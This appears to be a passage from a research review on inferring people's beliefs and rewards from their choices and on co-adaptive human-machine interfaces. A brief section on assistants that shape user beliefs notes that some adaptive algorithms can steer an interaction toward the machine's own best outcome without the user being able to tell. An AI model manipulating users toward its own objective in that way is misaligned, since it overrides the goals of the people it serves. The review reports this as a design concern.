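1 + |S|(|A| − 1) + |S|²|A|.

With 10 states and 3 actions, there are 20 choice probabilities but 321 unknowns: 1 discount factor, 20 rewards, and 300 believed transition probabilities. Only 291 of the unknowns are free, because the believed probabilities of the next state must sum to one for each state and action.

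Assuming rational expectations removes all the unknown beliefs. If the observer also assumes a discount factor, 20 rewards remain to be found from 20 choice probabilities. This is much of the assumption's appeal to economists, who often have records of what people did but not what those people expected.

One argument for assuming that people know the true dynamics is that they could learn them by watching an earlier generation. *Dynamic decisions under subjective expectations* (An, Hu and Xiao, 2018) attributes this point to the economist Charles Manski, who added that such learning fails if the dynamics change between generations or if the later generation cannot see the earlier one's full history. Evidence from firms fits that warning. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*, a survey by Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan (2021), notes that biased beliefs are more likely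 in new markets and after regulatory changes, and cites studies of newly deregulated telephone and electricity companies.

The count of 20 rewards depends on the observer knowing the reward of one reference action in every state. Without that knowledge, an observer can always fit the data perfectly by setting each action's reward to the logarithm of its probability. On the footbridge, that gives −0.13 for taking the bridge and −2.13 for taking the road. Every future state then has a value of zero, so beliefs about what happens next make no difference. Under these rewards, the walker would keep crossing at the same rate whatever they learned about the risk.

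### Known rewards on a tennis court

The most direct remedy is to observe people whose reward is already known. Inverse soft Q-learning does this with training tasks set by an experimenter, and sport provides similar tasks without one. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025) studied whether professionals serve to the receiver's left, right or body. The server's reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. According to Rawat and Rust, knowing this reward and restricting the form beliefs can take makes it possible to identify how servers think each direction affects their chance of winning.

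A simplified version shows what the restrictions do. At 40–30, the server wins the game if they win the point, and the score goes to deuce if they lose it. At 30–40, winning the point brings the score to deuce and losing it loses the game. Let V be the server's estimate of their chance of winning the game from deuce, and let d be how much they think serving left instead of right raises their chance of winning the point. Serving left is then worth (1 − V)d more than serving right at 40–30, and Vd more at 30–40.

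A server who goes left 55% of the time at 40–30 and 65% at 30–40 has log odds of about 0.2 and 0.6. Their ratio of about 3 implies that V = 0.75. If the server also thinks they are equally likely to win every point after deuce, they believe that chance is about 63%. The calculation works only if d is the same at both scores. It does not reveal d, because a server who sees a small difference and chooses consistently behaves like one who sees a large difference and chooses more randomly.

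Anderson and colleagues rejected the equilibrium prediction that every serving strategy gives the same chance of winning the game. For most of the elite servers, they calculated a strategy that would win significantly more often than the one the player used. False beliefs could explain this, but players might also be saving energy or holding back a favourite serve for a later game. However, Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, examined nearly half a million serves and found that men's win rates were remarkably close to equilibrium predictions, which would leave less error for false beliefs to explain.

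On the footbridge, an experimenter could make the reward known by fitting the walker with a safety harness and charging a fine worth 10 units for each slip. Suppose the walker crosses 92% of the time. The log odds of crossing are about 2.5, so 3 − 10p = 2.5 and the believed slip rate p is 0.05. We already know from the walker's ordinary evenings that pC = 1, so the harm from a real fall, C, is 20.

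This assumes that the harness does not change how likely the walker thinks they are to slip. It also requires precise data, because a share of 90% would have implied that C is about 12, and a share of 94% that it is about 40. Estimating p with a standard error of half a percentage point would take about 5,700 crossing decisions with a fine of 10. With a fine of 60, this walker would find the routes equally attractive, and about 44 decisions would give the same precision. Data from 100 ordinary evenings would also leave a standard error of about 0.3 on the product pC.

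### When a deadline approaches

An and colleagues asked what an observer can learn without knowing the reward. Their main result concerns decisions with a final period, such as work before retirement. They assume that rewards and beliefs stay the same over time, so any change in behaviour comes from the approaching end. In the notation of the footbridge example,

log( πₜ(a | s) / πₜ(a₀ | s) ) = R(s, a) − R(s, a₀) + γ Σₛ′ [ B(s′ | s, a) − B(s′ | s, a₀) ] Vₜ₊₁(s′),

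where t is the period and a₀ is the reference action. Subtracting the same equation for the previous period cancels the rewards. What remains links the change in choices to the believed dynamics and the change in future value. An and colleagues use several periods to eliminate the future values as well, which leaves a formula for the beliefs in terms of the choice probabilities.

The logic is easiest to see with data from the final period. Suppose a skier decides each morning whether to ski or stay in. On the last day of a holiday there is no later skiing to protect, so the choice depends only on that day's reward. Over many holidays, the skier goes out on 88% of last days when fit and 5% when injured. Skiing is therefore worth about 2 more than staying in when the skier is fit, and about 3 less when injured.

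If staying in is worth zero whether or not the skier is injured, the soft value of the last day is log(1 + e²) = 2.13 for a fit skier and log(1 + e⁻³) = 0.05 for an injured one. An injury the day before would therefore reduce the value of the last day by 2.08. On that earlier day, the fit skier goes out only 83% of the time, so their log odds of going out are 0.42 lower than on the last day. If we ignore discounting and assume they see no risk in staying in, they must think skiing carries a 0.42/2.08 = 20% chance of injury.

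The method's weak point is the value it assumes for the reference action. If lying injured on the sofa is actually worth −2, the skier makes the same choices on the last day, but an injury loses them 4.08. The same 83% then implies a believed risk of only 10%. The method also gives wrong results if a person really changes over time. A skier who cares less about one more run as the holiday goes on would seem to have different beliefs about injury, and An and colleagues assume that no learning occurs.

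The general theorem also requires the observer to know the discount factor and the distribution of people's passing whims. The observer must also know what people believe about one action in one state, because choices reveal only differences between beliefs. With J states and no data from the final period, the method needs 2J consecutive periods of data. Knowing people's beliefs about one action in every state reduces this to J + 1.

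Where there is no final period, behaviour settles into a steady pattern, so comparing periods cannot separate beliefs from rewards. An and colleagues instead use a second state variable, such as a wage, whose changes people predict correctly. They assume that reward rises in a straight line with the wage, and that they already know people's beliefs about the reference action. Any curve in the log odds of choosing an action as the wage rises must then come from expectations about the future, and they can use it to infer the remaining beliefs.

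In simulations, wrongly assuming rational expectations shifted the estimated rewards by 22% to 40%, and the error was as large with 2,500 people as with 300. The new method recovered the rewards well but was much less precise about beliefs. In one set of simulations, the estimate of a believed probability whose correct value was 0.6 had a standard error of 0.36, even with 2,500 people followed for six periods. Estimates of beliefs can therefore be very imprecise in practice even when a theorem guarantees that unlimited data would determine those beliefs.

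The researchers applied the method to American survey records of women aged 39 to 60, and assumed that each woman and her husband decided together whether she would work. They divided household income into three bands and assumed that high-income households with a working wife predicted their income correctly. They estimated that middle-income households with a working wife believed they had a 55.6% chance of staying in the same band, while the real chance was 92.1%. These households apparently thought they had a 24.3% chance of falling to the lowest band, compared with 6.9% in reality, and a 20.1% chance of rising to the highest, compared with 1.1%.

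The 2018 paper also gives the last two pairs of figures for low-income households in which the wife does not work, so one of the two passages is probably mistaken. The estimated beliefs also had little effect on behaviour. Correcting them would have raised the chance that a low-income woman of 55 worked from 45.9% to 47.5%. Telling those two percentages apart would take nearly 4,000 observations of such women, but the whole sample began with 1,767 women. The estimate pools choices across ages and incomes, but it still relies on inferring large errors of belief from small differences in choice. In the journal version, An, Hu and Xiao (2021) again conclude that workers do not hold rational expectations about their income.

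### Something that changes only the belief

An observer can also look for a variable that affects a person's expectations but has no direct effect on their reward. Economists call the assumption of no direct effect an exclusion restriction. Victor Aguirregabiria and Arvind Magesan used one to study competition between McDonald's and Burger King in Britain, as Aguirregabiria and colleagues describe. The companies' unknown beliefs were about what the rival would do rather than how the physical world worked, but the rival's response is part of the dynamics for a firm choosing where to open.

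In a hypothetical example, a café owner is deciding whether to open a branch, and a rival can open branches cheaply near its own depot. The depot's location affects the café's profits only through what the rival does. If the owner thinks the rival will open with probability b, the value of opening is k − mb, where k is the profit without competition and m is the loss from it.

| Distance to the rival's depot | Real chance that the rival opens | Share of towns where the café opens | Log odds |
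|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 10% | 69% | 0.8 |
| Middling | 50% | 60% | 0.4 |
| Near | 90% | 31% | −0.8 |

If the café's beliefs were correct everywhere, its log odds would fall by equal amounts across the two steps in the table. They fall by 0.4 and then 1.2, so the beliefs must be wrong somewhere. To find out where, the observer needs to know the belief at two distances, because k and m are both unknown. If the café is right about near and far towns, k is 1 and m is 2. The 60% share then implies that the café believes the rival has a 30% chance of opening in middling towns.

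This answer depends on having those two beliefs right. If the café thought the chances were 30% in far towns and 70% in near ones, m would be 4, and an observer who assumed its beliefs were accurate would estimate half the true effect of competition. Aguirregabiria and Magesan found significant evidence in their data that Burger King's beliefs were wrong. They also found that assuming accurate beliefs caused the same kind of bias, making competition seem substantially less important than it was.

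Rain could serve the same purpose in the footbridge example, since it changes the chance of a fall but perhaps not how much a fall hurts. One night when the walker is known to judge the risk correctly would be enough, because the bridge is already known to save 3 units.

### Asking people what they expect

This inference would be unnecessary if people could state their beliefs. Manski has long argued that economists should collect such statements, and An and colleagues list studies that use them in the model in place of B. Some of these studies use how long people expect to live to explain saving or smoking. One survey found that expected lifespans differed from actuarial figures by enough to make young people save 30% too little and retired people spend their savings 15% too slowly, though estimates were about right at age 68. Surveys can therefore supply the occasional known belief that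 the other designs require.

But surveys of this kind are rare, and nobody can go back and ask the people in an old data set. Small errors in an answer can also greatly change the inferred reward. If a walker believes the slip rate is 5% but rounds it to 10%, the inferred penalty for a fall is 10 instead of 20. If they round it to zero, no finite penalty can explain why they ever took the road for fear of falling.

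People may also be unable to report the belief they act on. The volunteers who adapted to Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi's force field pushed against a force that many said they no longer felt. For slow, deliberate choices, such as which route to take or whether to retire, people are more likely to use the probability they state. Rafferty and colleagues' spaceship players, for example, usually planned flights that matched what they said about the buttons.

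### Changing the dynamics

The remaining approach is to change how the world responds to the person's actions and see whether their choices change. Suppose the council spreads grit on the footbridge, which lowers the true slip rate from 0.4 to 0.1, and puts up a sign giving the new rate. The walker believes the sign and now takes the bridge on 73% of evenings. The log odds of crossing are 1, so 3 − 0.1C = 1 and C is 20, the same value found using the fines. The walker crosses less often than before, even though the bridge is safer, because they used to think the slip rate was 0.05.

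Rawat and Rust cite a general theorem of this kind, published by Haoyang Cao and colleagues in 2021. A person's rewards can be identified, up to a constant added to all of them, from their choices in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics. This works because a reward for taking an action can produce the same choices as a reward for where the action leads, but only while the dynamics stay the same. If a path leads to a garden half the time, a walker who values the garden at 2 will take the path as often as one who values the path itself at 1. Once the path always leads to the garden, only the first walker will take it more often.

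Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which dynamics an observer should choose. Their algorithm selects environments from a fixed set for an expert to demonstrate in. It measures how informative an environment is by how strongly the best policy there responds to small changes in the reward. If a change in the reward would not alter that policy, no number of demonstrations in that environment can detect it. The algorithm first tries each environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly chooses the one that would be most informative about whatever is still uncertain.

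The footbridge example shows why the rough estimate has to come first. When the person is told the slip rate is p, the information each evening gives about C is proportional to p² π(1 − π), where π is the share of evenings they take the bridge. The table gives the number of evenings needed to estimate a C of 20 with a standard error of 2.

| Slip rate the walker is told | Share on the bridge | Evenings needed |
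|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 88% | about 950 |
| 0.10 | 73% | about 130 |
| 0.20 | 27% | about 30 |
| 0.40 | under 1% | about 240 |

At a low rate, the cost of a fall hardly affects the choice, and at a high rate the choice is so obvious that it reveals little. The best rate depends on the value being estimated. If C were 2.5, a rate of 0.20 would need about 5,700 evenings to give the same 10% precision.

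In one test by Villin and colleagues, a simulated expert moved through mazes with three possible goals. A version of the algorithm that skipped the first stage was as accurate after 20 demonstrations as a fixed rotation through the 100 mazes was after 100. This version often chose mazes with no route to any goal. An expert who wanders aimlessly in such a maze reveals that no square they can reach is worth more than another. When all the environments revealed the same things about the reward, choosing between them brought no advantage.

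The researchers also prove that the learned reward's error across the available environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. A further error can remain in environments outside that set. If none of the available environments reveals some part of the reward, more demonstrations in them will not help the learner infer that part.

### When the person does not notice

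These results assume that the demonstrator knows the dynamics of every environment. Villin and colleagues' simulated experts followed the best policy in each maze from the first step. A person may need hundreds of attempts to adapt to a new force on their arm, and may not notice a subtle change.

Under that assumption, a second environment with 10 states and 3 actions adds 20 new choice probabilities and no new unknowns. If the person may be wrong about how that environment works, it also adds up to 300 new beliefs to infer, so the unknowns outnumber the choice probabilities by more than before.

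The footbridge gives an extreme case. Suppose the council spreads the grit without putting up a sign and the walker does not notice. The walker still crosses on 88% of evenings. An observer who thinks the walker knows about the grit would infer a C of 2.5 from the old evenings and 10 from the new ones. That contradiction would at least be a warning. But if the observer also had to estimate how much effort the bridge saves, they could fit both sets of evenings perfectly by setting the saving to 2 and C to zero. A walker who dreads falling would then appear not to mind it at all.

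Partial belief causes a smaller error. If the walker reads the sign but averages its 0.1 with their old estimate of 0.05, they will cross on 82% of evenings, and the observer will infer a C of 15. Villin and colleagues extend their guarantees to imperfect experts, with an extra error proportional to how far the expert falls short of the best policy. This helps when the lapses are small, but the overconfident walker loses more than 4 units an evening on the original bridge, so the guarantee would be of little use for them.

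### People who differ from one another

Economists often have only a few choices from each person, so they have to pool choices across people. Suppose half of a group believes the slip rate is 0.05 and has a C of 20, while the other half knows it is 0.4 and has a C of 2.5. Both halves take the ordinary bridge 88% of the time. With the harness and a fine of 10, the first half crosses 92% of the time and the second 27%, for an average of about 60%. Fitting a single belief and C to the group's averages gives a belief of 0.26 and a C of 3.8, which describe nobody in the group.

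An and colleagues can allow for a known number of types of people, using earlier and later choices to help identify each person's type. Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, reached a less encouraging result for one-off choices in which learning about the options takes effort. Choices can reveal even mistaken prior beliefs if people do not differ in ways hidden from the observer. When people do differ in such ways, the observer can recover their beliefs only by assuming that those beliefs are not too far from the truth.

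### A protocol for an experimenter

An experimenter who can run several sessions with one person can combine these designs, using each to check an assumption behind another. In the footbridge example, the experimenter might take the following steps.

1. Decide what the estimate is for. If the question is how a toll of 1 unit would affect crossings, the answer is 73% for every pair of p and C that fits the record, and the ordinary evenings are enough. Predicting the effect of new information or a new bridge requires separating the two.

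2. Measure how consistently the person chooses when there is no risk. Someone who follows the soft-optimal rule in these units will take a route that is better by 1 unit 73% of the time, and one that is better by 2 units 88% of the time. If they are more or less consistent, rescale the later results.

3. Add the harness and the fines, and raise the fine until the person divides their choices about evenly. Then try amounts on either side. With a believed slip rate of 0.05, fines of 30, 60 and 90 should give 82%, 50% and 18%. If the log odds do not fall in a straight line, a single fixed belief is probably the wrong explanation.

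4. Ask the person what they think the slip rate is. Do this after the choices with fines, so that the question cannot influence them. A large disagreement with the inferred rate is a reason to check the earlier steps before relying on either figure.

5. Change the real slip rate to 0.1, explain the change, and let the person practise in the harness. Then repeat the choice with a fine of 60. They should cross 5% of the time if they fully accept the new rate, 18% if they split the difference with their old belief, and 50% if they ignore it. Continue only when their choices have settled, and use the rate those choices imply, even if it differs from the one on the sign.

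6. Remove the harness and fines and record ordinary crossings on the safer bridge. About 130 evenings would give a reasonable estimate of C. Compare it with the estimate from the original evenings and step 3. If they disagree, the harness, the fines or the explanation may have changed something besides the intended belief or reward.

7. Predict the person's choices in a situation that played no part in the estimates, and then test the prediction. If the slip rate rises to 0.2 and they know it, someone with a C of 20 should cross 27% of the time. A short-sighted planner or someone who ignores part of the situation may fail this test after passing the others.

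8. If several values of C still fit, choose an action that is tolerable under all of them. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose minimising the largest possible loss and using its size to judge whether the data are good enough. If C could be anywhere from 5 to 20 and the slip rate is back at 0.4, a wheelchair that takes the road gives up at most 1 unit, while one that takes the bridge could cost its user 5.

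## People whose model changes while an assistant learns it

An experimenter can explain a change to the footbridge and wait for the walker's choices to settle before measuring anything. But an assistant usually has to help people while they are still learning, and its help changes the experiences they learn from.

Suppose a person uses a control whose true gain is 2, so a command of 5 moves a cursor 10 units. The person starts by believing the gain is 1, so to move the cursor 10 units they first give a command of 10, and it moves 20. After each trial, they close 20% of the gap between their belief and the gain they saw. Without help, their belief rises to 1.2 after one trial, 1.67 after five and 1.89 after ten.

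Suppose an observer estimated the belief at the start, and a computer begins to use that estimate after the fifth trial. It applies internal-to-real dynamics transfer, so it produces the movement the person would expect if that estimate were still correct. The person wants to move 10 units and gives a command of 10/1.67, or about 6. The computer treats this as a request for 6 units, and the cursor stops 4 units short. The person has seen a gain of 1. After five such trials, their belief has fallen to 1.22, and they have lost about two-thirds of what they had learned.

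If the computer had corrected them perfectly from the first trial, they would have expected 10 units, seen 10 units and learned nothing. They would still have overshot by 10 the first time they used the control without help.

Updating the estimate does not solve this. Whatever the true gain is, the person sees a gain equal to the computer's current estimate, so their belief moves towards the estimate while the estimate moves towards their belief. If the belief starts at 1.67 and the estimate at 1, they meet at 1.34 when each closes 20% of the gap per trial, and at 1.54 when the computer closes 80% and the person still closes 20%. Nothing pulls either number towards the true gain of 2, so a person whose expectations are always met may still be wrong about the machine.

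### Decoders that change during use

Researchers who build brain-computer interfaces have worked on this problem for years. The decoder, the algorithm that applies the BCI mapping, often changes while the user is learning to control it. In closed-loop decoder adaptation, the computer keeps adjusting the decoder during use. One such algorithm is SmoothBatch, which Amy Orsborn and colleagues introduced in 2012. Madduri (2024), in *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, gives its update rule as

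new decoder = α × old decoder + (1 − α) × decoder that best fits the latest data.

Finding the best fit requires knowing what the user was trying to do. The computer usually uses a stand-in for this, such as a straight movement to the target. Merel, Carlson and colleagues (2016), in *Neuroprosthetic Decoder Training as Imitation Learning*, show that this amounts to training the decoder to copy an expert who supplies the intended movement. The method therefore takes the goal as given, as Golub and colleagues did with their monkeys. *Guiding functional reorganization of motor redundancy using a body-machine interface* warns that such adaptation may not be feasible when nobody can reasonably estimate what the user intends.

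The user's brain also adapts, at several speeds. According to Dadarlat, Canfield and Orsborn (2023), in *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces*, the brain can counteract a rotated mapping within tens to hundreds of trials. It takes several days to learn an entirely new mapping or adjust to a change that requires new patterns of neural activity. Once learned, a new mapping resists interference and the user can recall it later. A decoder that changes every few minutes could prevent this slower learning from becoming stable.

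Theorists disagree about how much co-adaptation, in which user and machine learn about each other at the same time, can help. Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015), in *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, prove that under their assumptions it cannot beat the best fixed decoder combined with optimal learning by the user. *Co-adaptive learning over a countable space* (2016) shows that under mild assumptions co-adaptation can beat a fixed decoder. Even where the first result holds, co-adaptation could still help in practice, because a designer would have to find the best fixed decoder before the user had started to learn.

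### Two learners correcting the same error

In *A mathematical model for the two-learners problem* (2017), Müller, Vidaurre and colleagues modeled the human and the machine as two linear learning systems that share a loss function. Madduri reports that they also tested the model on people tracking a target with a mouse, and confirmed its prediction that the decoder's learning rate must stay within a certain range.

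In the gain example, the person wants the cursor to move 10, but a command of 10 moves it 20. If the person and the computer each correct the whole error, the person halves the command, the computer halves the gain, and the cursor moves only 5. If they then double the command and the gain, the cursor moves 20 again. If each had instead divided by about 1.4 at the first correction, the cursor would have moved 10.

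Madduri, working with Samuel Burden and Orsborn, treats co-adaptation as a game in which each player has its own cost. In the simplest version, the target is at distance τ. The user produces a signal Eτ, and the decoder multiplies it by D to move the cursor. The costs are

user's cost = (τ − DEτ)² + λE²

decoder's cost = (τ − DEτ)² + λD²

The first term is the tracking error and the second is the price of effort, set by λ. Each player repeatedly changes its own number in the direction that lowers its own cost. If λ is between zero and τ², the players can settle at

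E = D = √(1 − λ/τ²),

or at the same values with both signs reversed. These are Nash equilibria, where neither player can do better by changing alone. With τ at 1 and λ at 0.5, the cursor covers half the distance to the target, and with λ at 0.1 it covers 90%. If effort costs more than τ², both players end up doing nothing.

Madduri shows that when λ is 0.5, the players converge if both learning rates are between 0 and 1, and converge fastest if both are 0.5. The limits are this simple only because, at this λ, a small change by one player does not affect the other's next adjustment. When λ is 0.1, the same equations become unstable if both rates exceed about 0.56. A player learning at a rate of 0.6 would then converge if the other stayed still, but not if the other also learned at 0.6.

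The effort terms also determine how the players share the work. Without them, E = 1 with D = 1 and E = 2 with D = 0.5 both track the target perfectly.

### Fourteen people and a forearm interface

Madduri tested these predictions with an interface controlled by muscle activity. Fourteen people each wore 64 electrodes on one forearm and tried to keep a cursor on a moving target. Each person completed 16 five-minute trials. The trials combined two decoder learning rates, two penalties on decoder effort and two starting decoders, and all eight combinations appeared once in each half of the session. The starting decoders had random values, so people had little control at first.

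The computer updated the decoder about every 20 seconds. In the slow condition it kept 75% of the old decoder each time, and in the fast condition 25%. After three updates, the slow decoder still had 42% of its starting values and the fast one less than 2%.

Tracking improved significantly more with the slow decoder (p = 0.0001). The effort penalty and the starting decoder had no significant effect on tracking, but the penalty changed how much effort people put in, as the game had predicted. People were clearly also learning. The muscle activity they used for each direction changed during trials in all 14 participants, and their errors in the middle and at the end of trials were lower in the second half of the session.

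Madduri suggests that the fast decoder changed too quickly for people to match. The thesis also offers a simpler explanation, that random fluctuations in muscle activity affect a slow decoder less. A fast decoder depends heavily on the last 20 seconds of data, so these fluctuations would make it perform worse even for someone who had stopped learning. An experiment that kept the fast rate but used more data for each update could help separate the two explanations.

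Gillam (2026) reports in *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework* that the study has since appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Burden told Gillam that a rehabilitation device might use the same approach to draw out muscle activity that is hard to produce on request.

### Telling the user's learning from the decoder's

Madduri measured people's learning partly by fitting a control rule, Ê, to short stretches of data. It is the matrix that best predicts muscle activity u from the state of the task x:

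Ê = argmin_E Σ ‖u − Ex‖²

Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, objects that Ê can change even when the user does not. When the decoder changes, the user encounters different states, and the fit depends on those states.

Suppose someone pushes in proportion to the cursor's error but never harder than 5 units. When the error is 4, they push with 4 and the fitted slope is 1. If a worse decoder lets the error grow to 10, they push with 5 and the slope falls to 0.5, even though they are still following the same rule. Waggoner also proves that real changes can go unnoticed, because changes within one stretch of data can cancel out and leave the fit unchanged.

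The first problem arises only if people's control rules are nonlinear or noisy, since otherwise any sufficiently varied data would give the same matrix. Real muscles have limits, so the objection is reasonable. It does not affect the finding that people tracked better with the slow decoder, because Madduri measured tracking error directly. Madduri's comparison of muscle activity early and late in a trial is also less affected, because it sampled all directions of movement equally.

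The same difficulty arises when a study reports only how well user and machine perform together. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a review, describes a system that adjusted itself using the brain's responses to errors. In an experiment with 10 people, decoding accuracy rose by about 20% over six hours, but that figure alone does not show how much of the improvement came from the users.

Even a perfect estimate of the control rule would give only the person's policy. A weak push could come from someone who thinks the cursor is very responsive or from someone who dislikes effort.

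### Planning what the user will learn

Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, estimate how a person's belief changes as well as what it is. They represent the belief as a set of numbers, θ, which might describe a robot's inertia. A learning rule f updates θ after each observation:

θ(t+1) = f( θ(0), states up to t+1, actions up to t )

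They look for the rule and the starting belief that make the person's recorded actions most probable, by maximising

Σₜ log P( u(t) | x(t), θ(t) ),

where u(t) is the person's action in state x(t). The probability comes from soft-optimal choice, with the person planning at each moment as if their current belief were correct and the robot were not intervening.

Every change in θ gives the person a new policy, so the algorithm would have to solve a new planning problem at every time step. Tian and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the person's model of the dynamics is linear and the costs are quadratic. A standard equation from control theory then gives the policy directly, and how it changes with θ. The learning rule is a transformer, a type of neural network that processes sequences. It can represent many ways of learning, but it needs a lot of data.

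The robot then treats the person's belief as part of the state of the world and plans how to change it. Its reward for teaching is

−‖θ − θ\*‖² − ‖u_executed − u‖²,

where θ\* describes the true dynamics. The first term penalises a false belief and the second penalises interference with the person's commands.

In simulations, this robot corrected people's beliefs faster than practice alone or random disturbances did, and about as fast as a robot that knew the true learning rule. It usually stopped intervening once the belief was accurate, but it had to keep intervening with a simulated arm operator who learned only from large errors. All the simulated learners adjusted their beliefs to make the executed action look more sensible, as if the robot were demonstrating what to do. People who learn by comparing a movement with what they expected may respond differently.

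For the human study, 12 people practised steering a robot arm with finger gestures, and the researchers fitted one average learning rule to their data. Ten other people then moved the arm around a diamond of four goals while the software made it drift in one direction. Each person practised with the robot's teaching for one direction of drift and without it for another, making three attempts of about a minute in each condition.

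The robot taught people by exaggerating the drift at first. With this teaching, their commands were significantly closer to the best ones for the true dynamics (F(1,19) = 12.94, p = 0.001), but they did not feel that they performed better (p = 0.689) or understood the robot better (p = 0.299).

The same trick works in the gain example. If the computer shows a gain of 3 for two trials, the person's belief rises from 1 to 1.4 and then 1.72, more than five ordinary trials would raise it. But the person overshoots by 20 and then 11, compared with 10 and 7 in ordinary practice. Two more trials at a gain of 3 would also push their belief past 2.

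The human study is good evidence that a robot can improve what people do while it is teaching them, but weaker evidence that their beliefs became more accurate, because the researchers measured commands while the robot was still altering the arm's movements. A test with the teaching switched off in both conditions would show how much people had learned. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that if a person plans short-sightedly, the network will learn a belief that compensates for this, and the robot may then influence the person in unintended ways.

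### Whose goal the assistant serves

A robot that can change a person's beliefs can also change their aims. In another simulation by Tian and colleagues, a person steers an object towards one of three trays without noticing that only one has room. A robot whose model allowed for people changing their minds pushed harder at first and needed to help less later. A robot without this in its model eventually stopped pushing and carried out the person's commands.

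The researchers model the switch of trays as a change in reward, but they note that the reward could stay constant while the person's subgoals change. The second reading matters for inferring what people want, because a person who picks another tray after seeing that the first is full still wants the object put away and has only corrected a false belief about the current state.

Some recent algorithms influence people without estimating their beliefs or rewards. *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (2025) describes several that work directly from people's actions. One of these can steer the interaction to the machine's best outcome, even while the person responds optimally to the costs they perceive. *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (Isa, Ratliff and Burden, 2025) presents one that reaches the person's optimum instead. The designer's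 choice of algorithm therefore determines whose objective is optimized, and a user may not be able to tell which kind they are using.

Other researchers, including Stefanos Nikolaidis and colleagues in 2017, have modelled mutual adaptation between people and robots as a game. Tian and colleagues argue that these game models capture how people react to a robot but not whether they learn anything from it. In the gain example, someone who gives a smaller command because the computer is helping today may not have changed their mind about the control.

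Aronson and Short (2024), in *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems*, consider the problem from the user's perspective. People explore how an assistant behaves and adjust their commands to get what they want from it. They therefore have to learn the combined dynamics of the machine and the assistant, which change every time the assistant updates itself.

Aronson and Short analyse a common type of assistant that adds up evidence about the user's goal. Suppose each push towards a cup adds 1 to the log odds that the user wants the cup rather than a plate. After ten pushes the log odds are 10, and a user who changes their mind has to push towards the plate ten times to bring the odds back to even. Aronson and Short suggest giving old evidence less weight over time. If the assistant keeps 80% of the previous log odds at each step, ten pushes bring them to only 4.5, and three pushes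 the other way reverse them. An observer who ignored the assistant might attribute the ten pushes towards the plate to a false belief about the robot, when the user knows exactly how many pushes it takes to change the robot's estimate.

### Estimating belief, learning rate and goal together

A person's learning makes their belief harder to track, but it can help an assistant separate the belief from the goal. A single command of 10 could come from someone who wants to move 10 units and thinks the gain is 1, or from someone who wants to move 20 and knows the gain is 2. With practice, the first person's commands fall towards 5, while the second person keeps giving 10.

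If learning follows the simple rule in the example, three commands are enough to work out the person's learning rate and goal. The commands are 10, 8.33 and 7.35, and their reciprocals are 0.100, 0.120 and 0.136. The reciprocals rise by 0.020 and then by 0.016, which is 80% of the first step. The person therefore corrects 20% of their remaining error on each trial, and the reciprocals will level off at 0.2. That corresponds to a command of 5, which at a gain of 2 means the person wants to move 10 units.

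The calculation is very sensitive to small errors. An error of only 2% in the third command, making it 7.5, would have implied a goal of 12.5 units and a learning rate of 33%. Watching until the commands level off gives a much better estimate of the goal, and Waggoner likewise recommends longer experiments that do not keep restarting the decoder.

The calculation also assumes that the person's belief ends up correct. If the commands settle at 6, the person may want 12 units and understand the control, or may want 10 and have stopped learning at a belief of 1.67. Monkey A's extracted model, for example, never fully matched the new mapping. The early commands may also be misleading if one part of a person's belief changes quickly and another slowly, as happens with force fields. *Causes of Performance Degradation in Non-invasive Electromyographic Pattern Recognition* describes a similar model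 for users of muscle-controlled devices, in which the time to complete a trial falls quickly at first and then slowly.

If a person's goal can also change, an assistant can no longer tell from ordinary practice whether the person is learning or their goal is changing. Someone who knows the gain and gradually comes to want 10 units instead of 20 can give the same commands as someone who wants 10 throughout and is learning the gain. Tian and colleagues let either the believed dynamics or the reward change in each experiment, but never both.

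### When to help and when to hold back

A schedule for assistance has to balance the errors people make now against what they learn from those errors. The table compares five schedules over ten trials of the gain example. In this comparison, the computer always knows the person's current belief, which makes the assistance look better than it would be in practice.

| Assistance | Largest overshoot | Total overshoot | Belief after ten trials | Overshoot on the next trial without help |
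|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 34 | 1.89 | 0.6 |
| Full correction | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 10 |
| Full correction on every second trial | 10 | 27 | 1.67 | 2.0 |
| Half correction throughout | 5 | 26 | 1.65 | 2.1 |
| Correction that fades steadily from full to none | 3.7 | 26 | 1.66 | 2.0 |

The last three schedules teach about the same amount and cause about the same total error. Fading avoids large errors, which matters if the person is controlling a wheelchair or a robot arm instead of a cursor. Pausing the correction on some trials lets the observer see what the person does without it. These figures depend on the learning rule, and someone who learns only from large errors might learn nothing from fading.

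None of these studies compared pauses, fading and probe trials in real users, so the support for each comes from examples like this one and from experiments with other aims. Madduri's results favour slow updates when the decoder starts with random values. In the gain example, however, a slow update would keep the outdated estimate of 1 for longer and undo more of the person's learning. A slow update is safer once the estimate is good, and an assistant switched on after a break should check its estimate first.

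Zhao, Stealey and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct roles of neuronal phenotypes during neurofeedback adaptation*, separated the decoder's learning from the monkeys'. For the first ten minutes, the decoder adapted to the monkey while help with the cursor faded from 10% of its velocity to zero. The researchers then fixed the decoder for 336 trials and rotated it by 50 or 90 degrees for another 384. After the rotation, the cursor's paths curved at first and later straightened. Because the decoder was no longer adapting, the improvement had to come from the monkeys.

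An assistant that cannot stop adapting can use probe trials instead. Waggoner suggests making small random changes to the decoder, independent of what the user is doing. In the gain example, the computer might show a gain of 3 once, on the sixth trial. The learner's next command would then be 5.2 instead of 5.8. Someone who already knows the gain, no longer updates that belief, and is gradually changing their goal would not react to the probe.

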